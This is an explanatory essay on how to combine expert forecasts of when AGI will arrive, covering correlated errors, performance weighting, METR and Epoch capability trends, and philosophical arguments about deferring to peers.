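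Nobody knows how strongly forecasters' errors about AGI dates are correlated, because measuring that would take many resolved forecasts by the same people. In other fields the correlation is often high. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied forecasts of the American economy since 1968 and estimated correlations of about 0.8 for errors about growth and 0.6 for errors about inflation. For the shortest-range growth forecasts, averaging five economists' forecasts cut the mean squared error by 16% compared with using one, and averaging 15 cut it by 18%. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economic modelling and sports forecasting. Those figures may overstate the correlation between errors if they compare the experts' answers instead, since good forecasters also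 agree when they are right.

AI researchers' errors are probably correlated as well. All four AI results in the 2022 tournament exceeded what the experts expected, as they would if one surprise had affected every forecast. The true correlation may therefore be higher than 0.2, in which case assuming 0.2 would overstate how informative large surveys are.

Large surveys are still useful. A sample of 1,580 measures the opinions of people willing to answer much more precisely than a sample of 20 would, and it lets AI Impacts compare different wordings. But the arrival date can still be uncertain even when opinion is measured precisely. Earlier charts of the survey's results included a narrow band around the averaged curve, and Adamczewski worries that casual readers may have misunderstood it. The band shows how much the average might change with a different sample of respondents, not how much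 respondents disagree or how wrong they might all be.

Adding people who make different mistakes improves a forecast more than adding more researchers. If the correlation between researchers' errors is 0.2, doubling the number of researchers raises the equivalent number of independent opinions only from 4.987 to 4.994. Averaging the researchers' forecasts with those of an equally accurate group of economists, whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would raise it to about ten. The actual gain would be smaller, because the economists would have read about the same AI systems.

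### Weighting people by their record

The rules so far treat everyone equally. Cooke's classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for subjects such as nuclear safety, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts don't. Experts answer each question with a range, usually by giving the values they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

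Cooke scores the answers in two ways. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

and it falls to zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cutoff. The organisers then average the experts' forecasts using these weights.

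This simplified example counts only how often the answer falls outside an expert's 90% range. On ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should miss about one. Someone who misses one gets a calibration score of 0.65, because a perfectly calibrated expert would have a 65% chance of missing at least one. Someone who misses five gets 0.0016. Even if the second expert's ranges are narrow enough to earn three times the first's information score, the first gets more than 99% of the weight.

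The weights can matter more than the choice of pooling rule. If Ines, Jonas and Mei earned weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, their weighted average would be 15%. Swapping Ines's and Mei's weights would raise the average to 42.5%.

Performance weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair test needs different questions. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke ran such a test on 33 studies, setting the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that multiplies calibration by information. They won because their forecasts were about twice as informative, though the equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated on the held-out questions. Someone who mainly wants the answer to fall within the forecast range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

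Robert Clemen, who had worked with Winkler on the formula for dependent sources, had already challenged Cooke's evidence in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke's side replied that this test is unfair because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight for the test on that question. The dispute is partly about how to run the test, but both sides accept that performance weights do worse on new questions than on the questions used to set them.

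Benchmark scores might not help much as seed questions for AI, though they are the obvious choice. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI early forecast benchmarks about as well as people who expected it late, so the two groups would get similar weights.

Better seed questions would cover what researchers disagree about. An organiser could run a private trial and ask experts to predict the results before it publishes them. For example, they could predict how many of 200 insurance claims an AI agent will settle correctly without help, or how much its error rate will fall after three months in the same job. Other questions could cover chip production, the cost of running a model and the share of hospitals using AI for a particular task. The answers would arrive within months, and a skeptic and an optimist should give different ranges for at least some of them. But the weights would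 measure how well each expert predicts the near future of AI, and the organiser would have to assume that experts who do this well are also better at forecasting AGI.

### Letting forecasters argue

Forecasters can also exchange reasons before anyone pools their answers. The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, does this anonymously. Each person gives an estimate and reasons for it. An organiser sends everyone a summary, and they revise their estimates, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor or to admit a mistake. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simply pooling individual estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two.

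Suppose Ines moves from 5% to 12% after such an exchange, Jonas stays at 20% and Mei moves from 60% to 35%. They might have learned from each other, or Ines and Mei might have disliked being outliers. The organiser should ask Ines and Mei why they moved. If Mei now knows about a failed experiment, her move is informative. If she can't name a reason, the narrower range probably gives a false impression of certainty. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, warns that ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones, and that close agreement among them can understate the uncertainty. Discussion also makes people's errors more alike, which is another reason not to extremize afterwards.

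Structured debate brings opponents together to find the source of their disagreement. Ines and Mei could each say what she would forecast if an AI system clearly improved at one job over six months without retraining. If Ines would rise from 5% to 40% and Mei from 60% to 70%, seeing that improvement would narrow the gap between them from 55 points to 30. They would have found something worth testing, even if neither had changed her mind yet.

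The 2022 tournament paid participants to discuss forecasts in teams for months, making it a large test of whether arguing leads people to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. At the end, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

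Several participants replied to the announcement with possible reasons why the disagreement persisted. One said comment threads were a poor format for such complicated subjects and had wanted calls instead. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left many arguments with people on only one side. The tournament shows that months of paid written debate can leave a disagreement about AI almost intact, but a better format might have narrowed it more.

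The disagreement may also have lasted because little in the near future could settle it. One reader quoted the organisers' finding that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 short-term indicators. If both sides expect similar things over the next few years, what happens in that time can't easily help either side persuade the other.

### Keeping the split in the final forecast

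Ines, Jonas and Mei have the same arithmetic mean forecast for AGI by 2035, 28%, as three other researchers who say 25%, 28% and 32%. But the two groups' forecasts for later dates can be very different. The table shows the average probability within each group, assuming that each researcher's yearly probability of AGI arriving, if it hasn't already, stays constant from 2027.

| Forecasts for 2035 | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
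|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 28%, 32% | 2034 | 2045 | 2064 |
| 5%, 20%, 60% | 2034 | 2051 | 2110 |

The middle half of the combined forecast covers 30 years for the researchers who nearly agree and 76 years for those who don't. The second range should be wider, because the forecaster doesn't know whether to believe Mei, whose median is 2033, or Ines, whose median is in the 2140s. Reporting only the combined median of 2051 would hide their disagreement. That median is close to Jonas's, which is 2054, so a reader might think all three held roughly his view.

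Taking the median would also hide the split. The three people's curves never cross, so the median is Jonas's curve. Adamczewski found that the median also gave narrower forecasts than the arithmetic mean on the real survey. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, but is much surer that charts should show the range of answers. In his merged analysis, the middle half of researchers' answers ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines could do all human work by 2048. For full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100, many answers were near 0% and many others near 100%, so an average near the middle would match hardly anyone's answer.

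A wide split between answers doesn't always call for a wider forecast. If Ines uses "AGI" to mean a robot that can do every job and Mei uses it to mean a program that can do most office work, the forecaster should separate the two questions before pooling the answers. Adamczewski acknowledges that wording accounts for part of the spread in the AI Impacts answers. A forecaster can also drop an answer that rests on a clear mistake, such as a misread date. But dropping Ines's or Mei's answer just because it is far from the others would narrow the forecast without any new evidence about AGI.

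The split also helps a forecaster decide how to respond to news. Suppose Ines gives a 10% chance that an AI system will learn a job over several months by the end of 2028, Jonas gives 30% and Mei 80%. The forecaster initially considers each equally likely to have the right view of AI progress. If the milestone arrives, Bayes' rule raises Mei's weight from 33% to 67%, and the pooled chance of AGI by 2035 rises from 28% to 45%, even if nobody changes their 2035 forecast. If it doesn't arrive, her weight falls to 11% and the pooled chance falls to 17%. If all three had given the milestone the same chance, their weights would stay equal whether or not it arrived.

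## What if researchers' doubts contradict the measured trends?

Ines, Jonas and Mei could offer the forecaster only opinions, but there are also measurements of AI progress, which often point to earlier dates than most researchers give. Forecasters rely most on METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, both of which have risen steeply since 2024. Most doubts about extending these trends are about whether the conditions they depend on will stay the same.

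### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI systems more than two hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically. For most tasks it also pays skilled people to try them, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each AI system attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates success to task length, which can be written as

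P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. That doesn't make every task of this length a coin toss. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

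*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks, and found that the doubling time depends heavily on the starting year:

| Models released since | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days |
| 2024 | 89 days |

In that analysis, the 50% horizon was under 4 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR also can't distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 200-hour one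 if a system solves nearly every task in the set.

The choice of tasks also affects measured horizons well below that limit. When METR changed its task set and testing software, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

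Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length.

This affects which trend to extend. The best models were crossing the easy stretch during 2024. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes to an hour, or 3.6 doublings. In the next nine months it rose to 320 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. Someone who extended the first rate would have overestimated progress in the second period. The second rate, one doubling in just under four months, is safer to extend because it doesn't depend on the easy stretch.

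### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. A model can therefore get a high score by doing well on hard benchmarks, even if nobody tested it on the easy ones.

Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. It estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent rate.

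This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures depend largely on problems with checkable answers. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but warned that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics and that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

The index is also less reliable for the most capable models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Comparisons between those models then depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard.

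A five-point rise also doesn't always mean the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no AI measure works like a thermometer, where each degree adds the same amount of heat. A rise from 150 to 155 may change what AI can do much more or much less than a rise from 160 to 165. The scores are good evidence that Astra is better than GPT-5, but weaker evidence of how much better.

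### What has to stay the same

Extending either trend to forecast useful AI requires three assumptions, and researchers' doubts usually challenge one of them:

| Assumption | Doubts that challenge it |
|---|---|
| Inputs such as computing power, data and research effort keep growing as fast | Power stations, chip factories or investors can't keep up |
| The same growth in inputs keeps raising scores as much | Further scaling costs more and achieves less |
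| Higher scores mean that AI can do more useful work | AI is unreliable, or tests are too unlike jobs |

The table also shows which evidence could answer each doubt. Higher benchmark scores are good evidence against diminishing returns, but they can't show that the benchmark tasks resemble those in a job.

### Power, chips and money

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. They still think progress could plausibly slow or stop before 2030, for example because of shortages of data or energy, but that it could also continue at the present rate or speed up dramatically.

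Arithmetic supports the doubters in the long run. Suppose companies spend $700 billion on data centres this year and increase that by 75% every year. After three years they would be spending $3.75 trillion a year, over a tenth of the present American economy. Unless AI was already bringing in enormous revenue, investors would almost certainly stop funding it before then. Power and chips may run short sooner, because new power stations and chip factories take years to build.

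Even so, progress may not slow next year. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence that computing power, data or algorithms would become a major obstacle over the following 12 months. METR wasn't confident about this, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't easily check its judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

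Doubts about supply should therefore lower a forecast for 2032 more than one for 2028.

### Returns to further scaling

Marcus's claim about diminishing returns challenges the assumption that growth in inputs will keep raising scores as much. The Anthropic assessment is the best recent evidence against his claim. Anthropic's capability index, which is similar to Epoch's, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is sure that faster growth in computing power didn't cause this. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considers that share very uncertain.

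Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They and METR could both be partly right, since companies also spend money on staff and data. But if Imas and Garicano are right, the acceleration is weaker evidence against diminishing returns, because the company's inputs increased along with its output.

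The size of the acceleration also depends on which models an analyst includes. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph with different sets of models. A single jump when the Mythos models appeared, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the data quite well. METR acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. The evidence still counts against a slowdown up to October 2026, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that the pace of progress will double again.

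### From test scores to useful work

The doubters' strongest evidence is for a gap between how AI performs on tests and how it performs in jobs. METR itself says that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. Most jobs involve other people and results that software can't score, and AI did worse on METR's messier tasks.

Reliability explains part of the gap. METR's figures for Mythos Preview are roughly a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. On METR's curve, those figures imply a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. An employer who needed 99% reliability on 16-hour tasks would have to wait for almost eight more doublings, or about 31 months at four months each. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, but it expects them to follow a similar trend. If METR is right, the need for reliability delays useful AI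 by a couple of years without slowing progress.

Figures from inside OpenAI cast doubt on that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR-style curves through these figures give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, which is not far from the benchmark trend. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, so AI got much better at difficult tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

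The 80% figures are rough, because they come from extending each curve far below the task lengths in the table. However, Naam's analysis also gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks. He finds that this horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than one would predict from benchmarks. OpenAI's researchers may also have given AI harder work as it improved, which would hide some of the progress.

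Naam calculates that the horizons implied by ECI scores are 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its testers are skilled but new to the project, so they may need up to ten times as long as an expert who already knows it. Correcting for the full tenfold difference leaves a gap of three or four times, or about two doublings. If the gap stays that size, it only delays useful AI, by about eight months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be more serious because real work would then be on a slower path than the benchmarks, and no fixed delay could correct for that.

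Success also varies widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run its models. Some of METR's November tasks needed judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, though newer models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

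Tests of ordinary office work are more encouraging. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's answers to more than 6,000 kinds of task from across the American economy. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models produced work that a manager would accept without edits about 60% of the time in spring 2024 and over 70% by summer 2025. If this continues, AI would do 88% to 97% of such tasks acceptably by 2030. The researchers call that an upper bound, because growth in computing power or improvements in hardware or algorithms could slow down.

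These tasks don't cover whole jobs. The researchers kept only tasks that involve text and that an AI model predicted language models would speed up by at least 10%. They also counted work as "acceptable" if it met the minimum standard. The results still count against the idea that AI is useful only where a program can check its answers.

The same study shows why a doubling time can make progress sound more dramatic than it is. In its data, AI does only slightly worse on long tasks than on short ones, so raising success from 60% to 70% is equivalent to handling tasks about 43 times as long at 60%. The task length AI can handle at a fixed success rate therefore doubles every 2.7 months, while the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. The failure rate is probably more useful for judging when AI could replace a worker.

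In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, though the time horizons differed widely and much of the data was weaker. Doubts about whether test results carry over to jobs are therefore a better reason to expect AI to master some kinds of work years after others than to expect it to stop improving outside software.

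### A fast path and a slow path

An example shows how such doubts should change a forecast date. Suppose the 50% horizon is now 16 hours and we want to know when it will reach 167 hours, about a working month. That requires 3.4 doublings, which would take about 14 months on a fast path, with a doubling every 4 months, or about 41 months on a slow path, with a doubling every 12 months. The slow path could result if, for instance, growth in inputs fell from fourfold a year to about 60% a year and everything else stayed the same.

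The forecaster first gives the slow path a 30% chance. Researchers express doubts that are 1.5 times as likely on the slow path as on the fast one. That likelihood ratio raises the chance of the slow path to 39%. The median arrival time stays at 14 months because the fast path is still more likely. If the doubts are three times as likely on the slow path, its chance rises to 56% and the median rises to 41 months. The median moves from the fast path to the slow one only when the ratio exceeds 2.33.

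The jump is so sudden because the example allows only two dates. Suppose instead that each path has an 80% chance of reaching the target between about 30% earlier and 40% later than its central date. The median then moves more smoothly:

| Likelihood ratio of the doubts | Chance of slow path | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 30% | 12 months | 16 months | 31 months |
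| 1.5 | 39% | 13 months | 17 months | 37 months |
| 3 | 56% | 14 months | 29 months | 42 months |

The weaker doubts delay the median by less than two months but the 75% date by nearly six. They shift probability from the fast path to the slow one. The late dates move more because they come almost entirely from the slow path, while most dates near the median still come from the fast path. A forecaster who barely changes the median after hearing moderate doubts may therefore be responding correctly, as long as they also delay the later dates.

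The effect on the median also depends on the forecaster's starting probability. If the forecaster had given the slow path a 45% chance, the weaker doubts would have raised it to 55% and moved the median a long way.

The doubts matter more for distant targets. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which is 28 months on the fast path and seven years on the slow one. Seven years also leaves much more time for shortages of power or money to slow the growth in inputs. If the target is AGI, the forecaster also has to account for the chance that a long horizon on software tasks isn't enough.

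Researchers' judgements matter more now than they would if METR could still measure the horizon precisely. After a year, the horizon would be 128 hours on the fast path and 32 hours on the slow one, so precise measurements could show which path AI is on. But both figures are above 16 hours, where METR's older tasks stop being reliable.

### Has extrapolation beaten judgement?

In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend beat most participants' forecasts, and LEAP's panel later underestimated the time horizon. But forecasters have to choose which trend to extend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. Over the next 14 months, a seven-month doubling time would have given 4 hours, and a four-month doubling time about 11. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, so even the faster trend gave too low a forecast, though the measurement was at the edge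 of the range METR trusts.

Many forecasters expected the faster progress since 2024 to fade, and it didn't. The speed-up at Anthropic was also a surprise. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress in 2026 to run at only 1.15 to 1.3 times its earlier speed, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Extending Anthropic's earlier rate would have been less accurate than Greenblatt's forecast, because it implied no speed-up. In this case, judgement about how AI might help researchers gave a better forecast than the trend, though still too cautious a one.

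After METR's report, several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, moved their dates earlier. Zvi agrees with the direction, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research arrives that year at less than 50%. His caution makes sense, because extrapolating from an estimate of acceleration quickly magnifies small errors in it.

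*AI 2027* shows how an ambitious extrapolation can go wrong. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, with a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the one before. Some of its figures can now be compared with what happened:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | About 75%, and 80.9% by the end of the year |
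| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | At most 1.5 hours, and about 3 hours by May 2026 |
The horizon fell behind the curve early, although the largest AI company's revenue ran well ahead of the scenario. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A reader called this strong evidence against the scenario's curve, and couldn't see how a model with eight times that horizon would appear in 2025. None did, but METR published a figure more than seven times as high the following May. The reader was right about the curve's date, but someone who concluded that progress was slow would have been wrong within nine months.

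Opinions of *AI 2027* differ because people compare the scenario with different things. Zvi says that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam says the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100, though he acknowledges that its authors had expected a significant gap between METR's tasks and real ones.

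On the measures people have been able to check, Todd estimates that overall progress has run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which is a modest error. At that pace, something the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029. But Naam's evidence suggests that dependable work inside AI companies has fallen much further behind.

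## Should an outsider defer to researchers or judge the arguments?

Anyone can read METR's results and Naam's objections to them, and some people with no training in AI will then expect AGI earlier than most researchers do. Suppose one such careful reader, Nadia, gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035. She then learns that researchers in a large survey, using the same definition, give it 30%. She could adopt their figure, keep her own or settle somewhere in between. Philosophers have argued about this choice at length, mostly using simpler disagreements as examples.

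### Two answers to one restaurant bill

Two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in past disagreements, and neither is unusually tired or drunk tonight. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) argues that each friend should consider the two answers about equally likely. Similarly, if two equally good weather forecasters study the same data and give rain a 55% and a 45% chance, each should move towards the other.

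The first friend might object that the right answer is $43, so the other must have made a mistake. Christensen rejects this because it uses the disputed calculation to decide who is wrong. Evidence about who is wrong has to be independent of the disputed reasoning, as the friends' past records are. Nadia can therefore count researchers' wrong benchmark forecasts against them, but she can't dismiss them for doubting that AGI is near, because that is what she and they disagree about.

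Sometimes an answer is obviously wrong. If two friends each work out their share of a bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first can keep believing $43, because checking that no share exceeds the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. An outsider can use a similar check to see that the AI Impacts medians of 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation can't both be right, though not which one is wrong.

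*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) turns this approach into a general rule, the equal weight view. You estimate, without relying on your own reasoning about a question, how likely you are to be right if you and a particular adviser disagree about it. If you then disagree, that estimate becomes your probability of being right, adjusted only for the circumstances, such as weather so hot that your adviser can't think straight. The adviser is your peer if the estimate is 50% and your superior if it is lower.

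Elga defends the rule by imagining two people who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose one of them is 70% confident of being right each time they disagree. After 100 disagreements, that person would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and would conclude that the other is a poor judge. That conclusion is absurd, because they have learned only that they disagree. Nadia would make the same mistake if she lowered her opinion of every researcher who gave a later date than hers. After a hundred such forecasts, she would be almost certain that the profession forecasts badly, before any AGI forecast had come due.

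The number of peers also matters. Elga accepts that if 99 peers have each assessed a question independently, your assessment should get only a hundredth of the total weight. On that basis, a survey of 1,580 researchers would leave Nadia at about 30%. But if researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.2, their answers carry only about as much information as five independent ones. Nadia's forecast then gets a sixth of the weight, assuming she is as accurate as a typical researcher and her errors are unrelated to theirs, and a simple average puts her at 35%. The equal weight view doesn't always require simple averaging, but it gives a rough idea of the result.

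### Advisers who lack your evidence

Someone who trusts researchers' judgement completely still shouldn't always copy their figures. In another of Elga's examples, a weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but she doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew. In symbols,

P(A | adviser has probabilities P′) = P′(A | X),

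where A is the event, P′ stands for the adviser's probabilities and X is the information you have and the adviser lacks.

Nearly two years of results have come out since the latest AI Impacts survey, so Nadia should ask what the same people would say now. Because their dates have been getting earlier, she might guess that their 30% would have become 40%. But this is only a guess, and she may be tempted to imagine that well-informed researchers would agree with her.

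Elga argues that the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up their opinions on everything controversial, because they rarely count their opponents on such questions as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too.

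The question of when AGI will arrive is connected to other disputes in the same way, including what benchmarks measure and whether language models can reason. If Nadia thinks most researchers are wrong about these, she doesn't have to treat them as peers on the date. But she then risks listening only to people who already agree with her. Elga answers that his view still requires much more deference than most people show.

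Nadia is in a better position than Ann, because test results have settled some related questions. She can judge researchers by how well they predicted those results instead of by whether they share her opinions. She should judge herself the same way, because the AI Digest survey gives her no reason to think that expecting an early date makes her the better forecaster.

### When the evidence supports one side

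In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects the equal weight view, on which peers who disagree should split the difference. He defends the Total Evidence View, on which a reasonable belief depends on the original evidence as well as on what other people concluded from it. Suppose the available evidence supports a 20% chance of some event, but two people misread it and say 70% and 90%. If they treat each other as peers and split the difference, both end up at 80%. It would be strange if averaging two mistakes made that a reasonable belief.

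Nadia may therefore stay closer to 60% than the equal weight view allows if she has read the evidence correctly, but agreement from a few friends won't make her estimate reasonable if she has misread it. She can't easily tell which is true, since a mistaken argument can feel just as convincing as a sound one. Elga makes a similar point against the idea that whoever judged the evidence correctly may stand firm. Even if you were the better judge of the horse races, you couldn't learn that by comparing answers with your friend. So Kelly's view is more useful to Nadia as a reason to recheck her argument than as permission to ignore the survey.

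Small disagreements may not require anyone to change their estimate. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one of whom gives a claim 70% and the other slightly less. Kelly sees no reason for either to change, because each accepts that the other's figure is reasonable. Christensen discusses a larger gap, between two doctors choosing between two explanations of a patient's illness. One gives the first explanation 65% and the other gives it 35%, and the treatment for the first is excruciatingly painful. A doctor who admits that a colleague's opposite view is equally well supported can't comfortably insist on the painful treatment. Both examples seem right. Evidence about AGI isn't precise enough to distinguish 30% from 33%, so Nadia can ignore a gap of that size. A gap between 30% and 60% could change her decisions, so it needs an explanation.

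The equal weight view also counts against itself, as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Philosophers who seem to be peers disagree about it, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it. Christensen told the website 3:16 AM that he is less confident than he would be if all excellent epistemologists agreed with him, but he suspects he is still a bit more confident than his own view allows.

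The table shows what each approach implies for Nadia, using the invented figures above.

| How Nadia treats the researchers | Her chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Copies the survey | 30% |
| Counts the survey as five independent peers | 35% |
| Adopts what she thinks researchers would say now | 40% |
| Gives equal weight to one peer who says 30% | 45% |
| Follows the Total Evidence View | Depends on how well the evidence supports 60% |
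| Ignores them | 60% |

### Epistemic modesty and its critics

In 2017 Gregory Lewis defended epistemic modesty, a strong form of deference, on the Effective Altruism Forum. He distinguished what seems true by your own lights from what you should believe all things considered, when you count your own reasoning as just one opinion among those of peers and experts. Nadia's figure is 60% by her own lights but might be 35% all things considered, and on Lewis's view she should base her decisions on the 35%.

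She should still tell other people her original estimate of 60%. If ten forecasters each defer to the others and publish only the result, a reader may count ten independent opinions when there are only two or three. Some forecasters therefore publish figures close to what they believed before deferring. Readers need to know whether a figure already includes deference, because if it does, they shouldn't count it as another independent opinion.

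Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017. He accepts that an ordinary person can rarely outguess the stock market, because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by trading on it, which corrects the price. But he argues that many other institutions offer no such reward for correcting errors. He gives the example of his wife, who had severe winter depression that ordinary light boxes hadn't cured. He found no studies of much brighter lighting, so he filled their home with bulbs and reported that it helped. He thinks people should ask whether experts had the means and incentive to find the right answer before assuming they found it.

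The median date in a survey does badly on this test because nobody profits from correcting it and AI Impacts doesn't pay for accuracy. That is a reason to trust the median less, but not to think it too late. Nobody pays Nadia for accuracy either. Yudkowsky could also try the lights and see within weeks whether they seemed to work, whereas Nadia may have to wait until 2035 to learn whether she was right. His approach works best where an outsider can test an idea easily, and AGI dates are very hard to test.

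### The same dispute about AI dates

People who expect AGI late often appeal to modesty, arguing that nobody has given a principled reason to prefer much earlier dates to the ones researchers and superforecasters give. They also warn that predictions of AGI next year spread more widely than predictions of AGI next century, so the forecasts people happen to hear are a biased sample. This is a good reason for Nadia to start from a survey rather than from podcasts.

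The argument for modesty also applies to skeptics. Someone who gives AGI less than a 0.1% chance before 2033 disagrees with researchers far more than Nadia does. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027. A skeptic who deferred to them as consistently as Nadia is supposed to would have to raise the 0.1% about a hundredfold.

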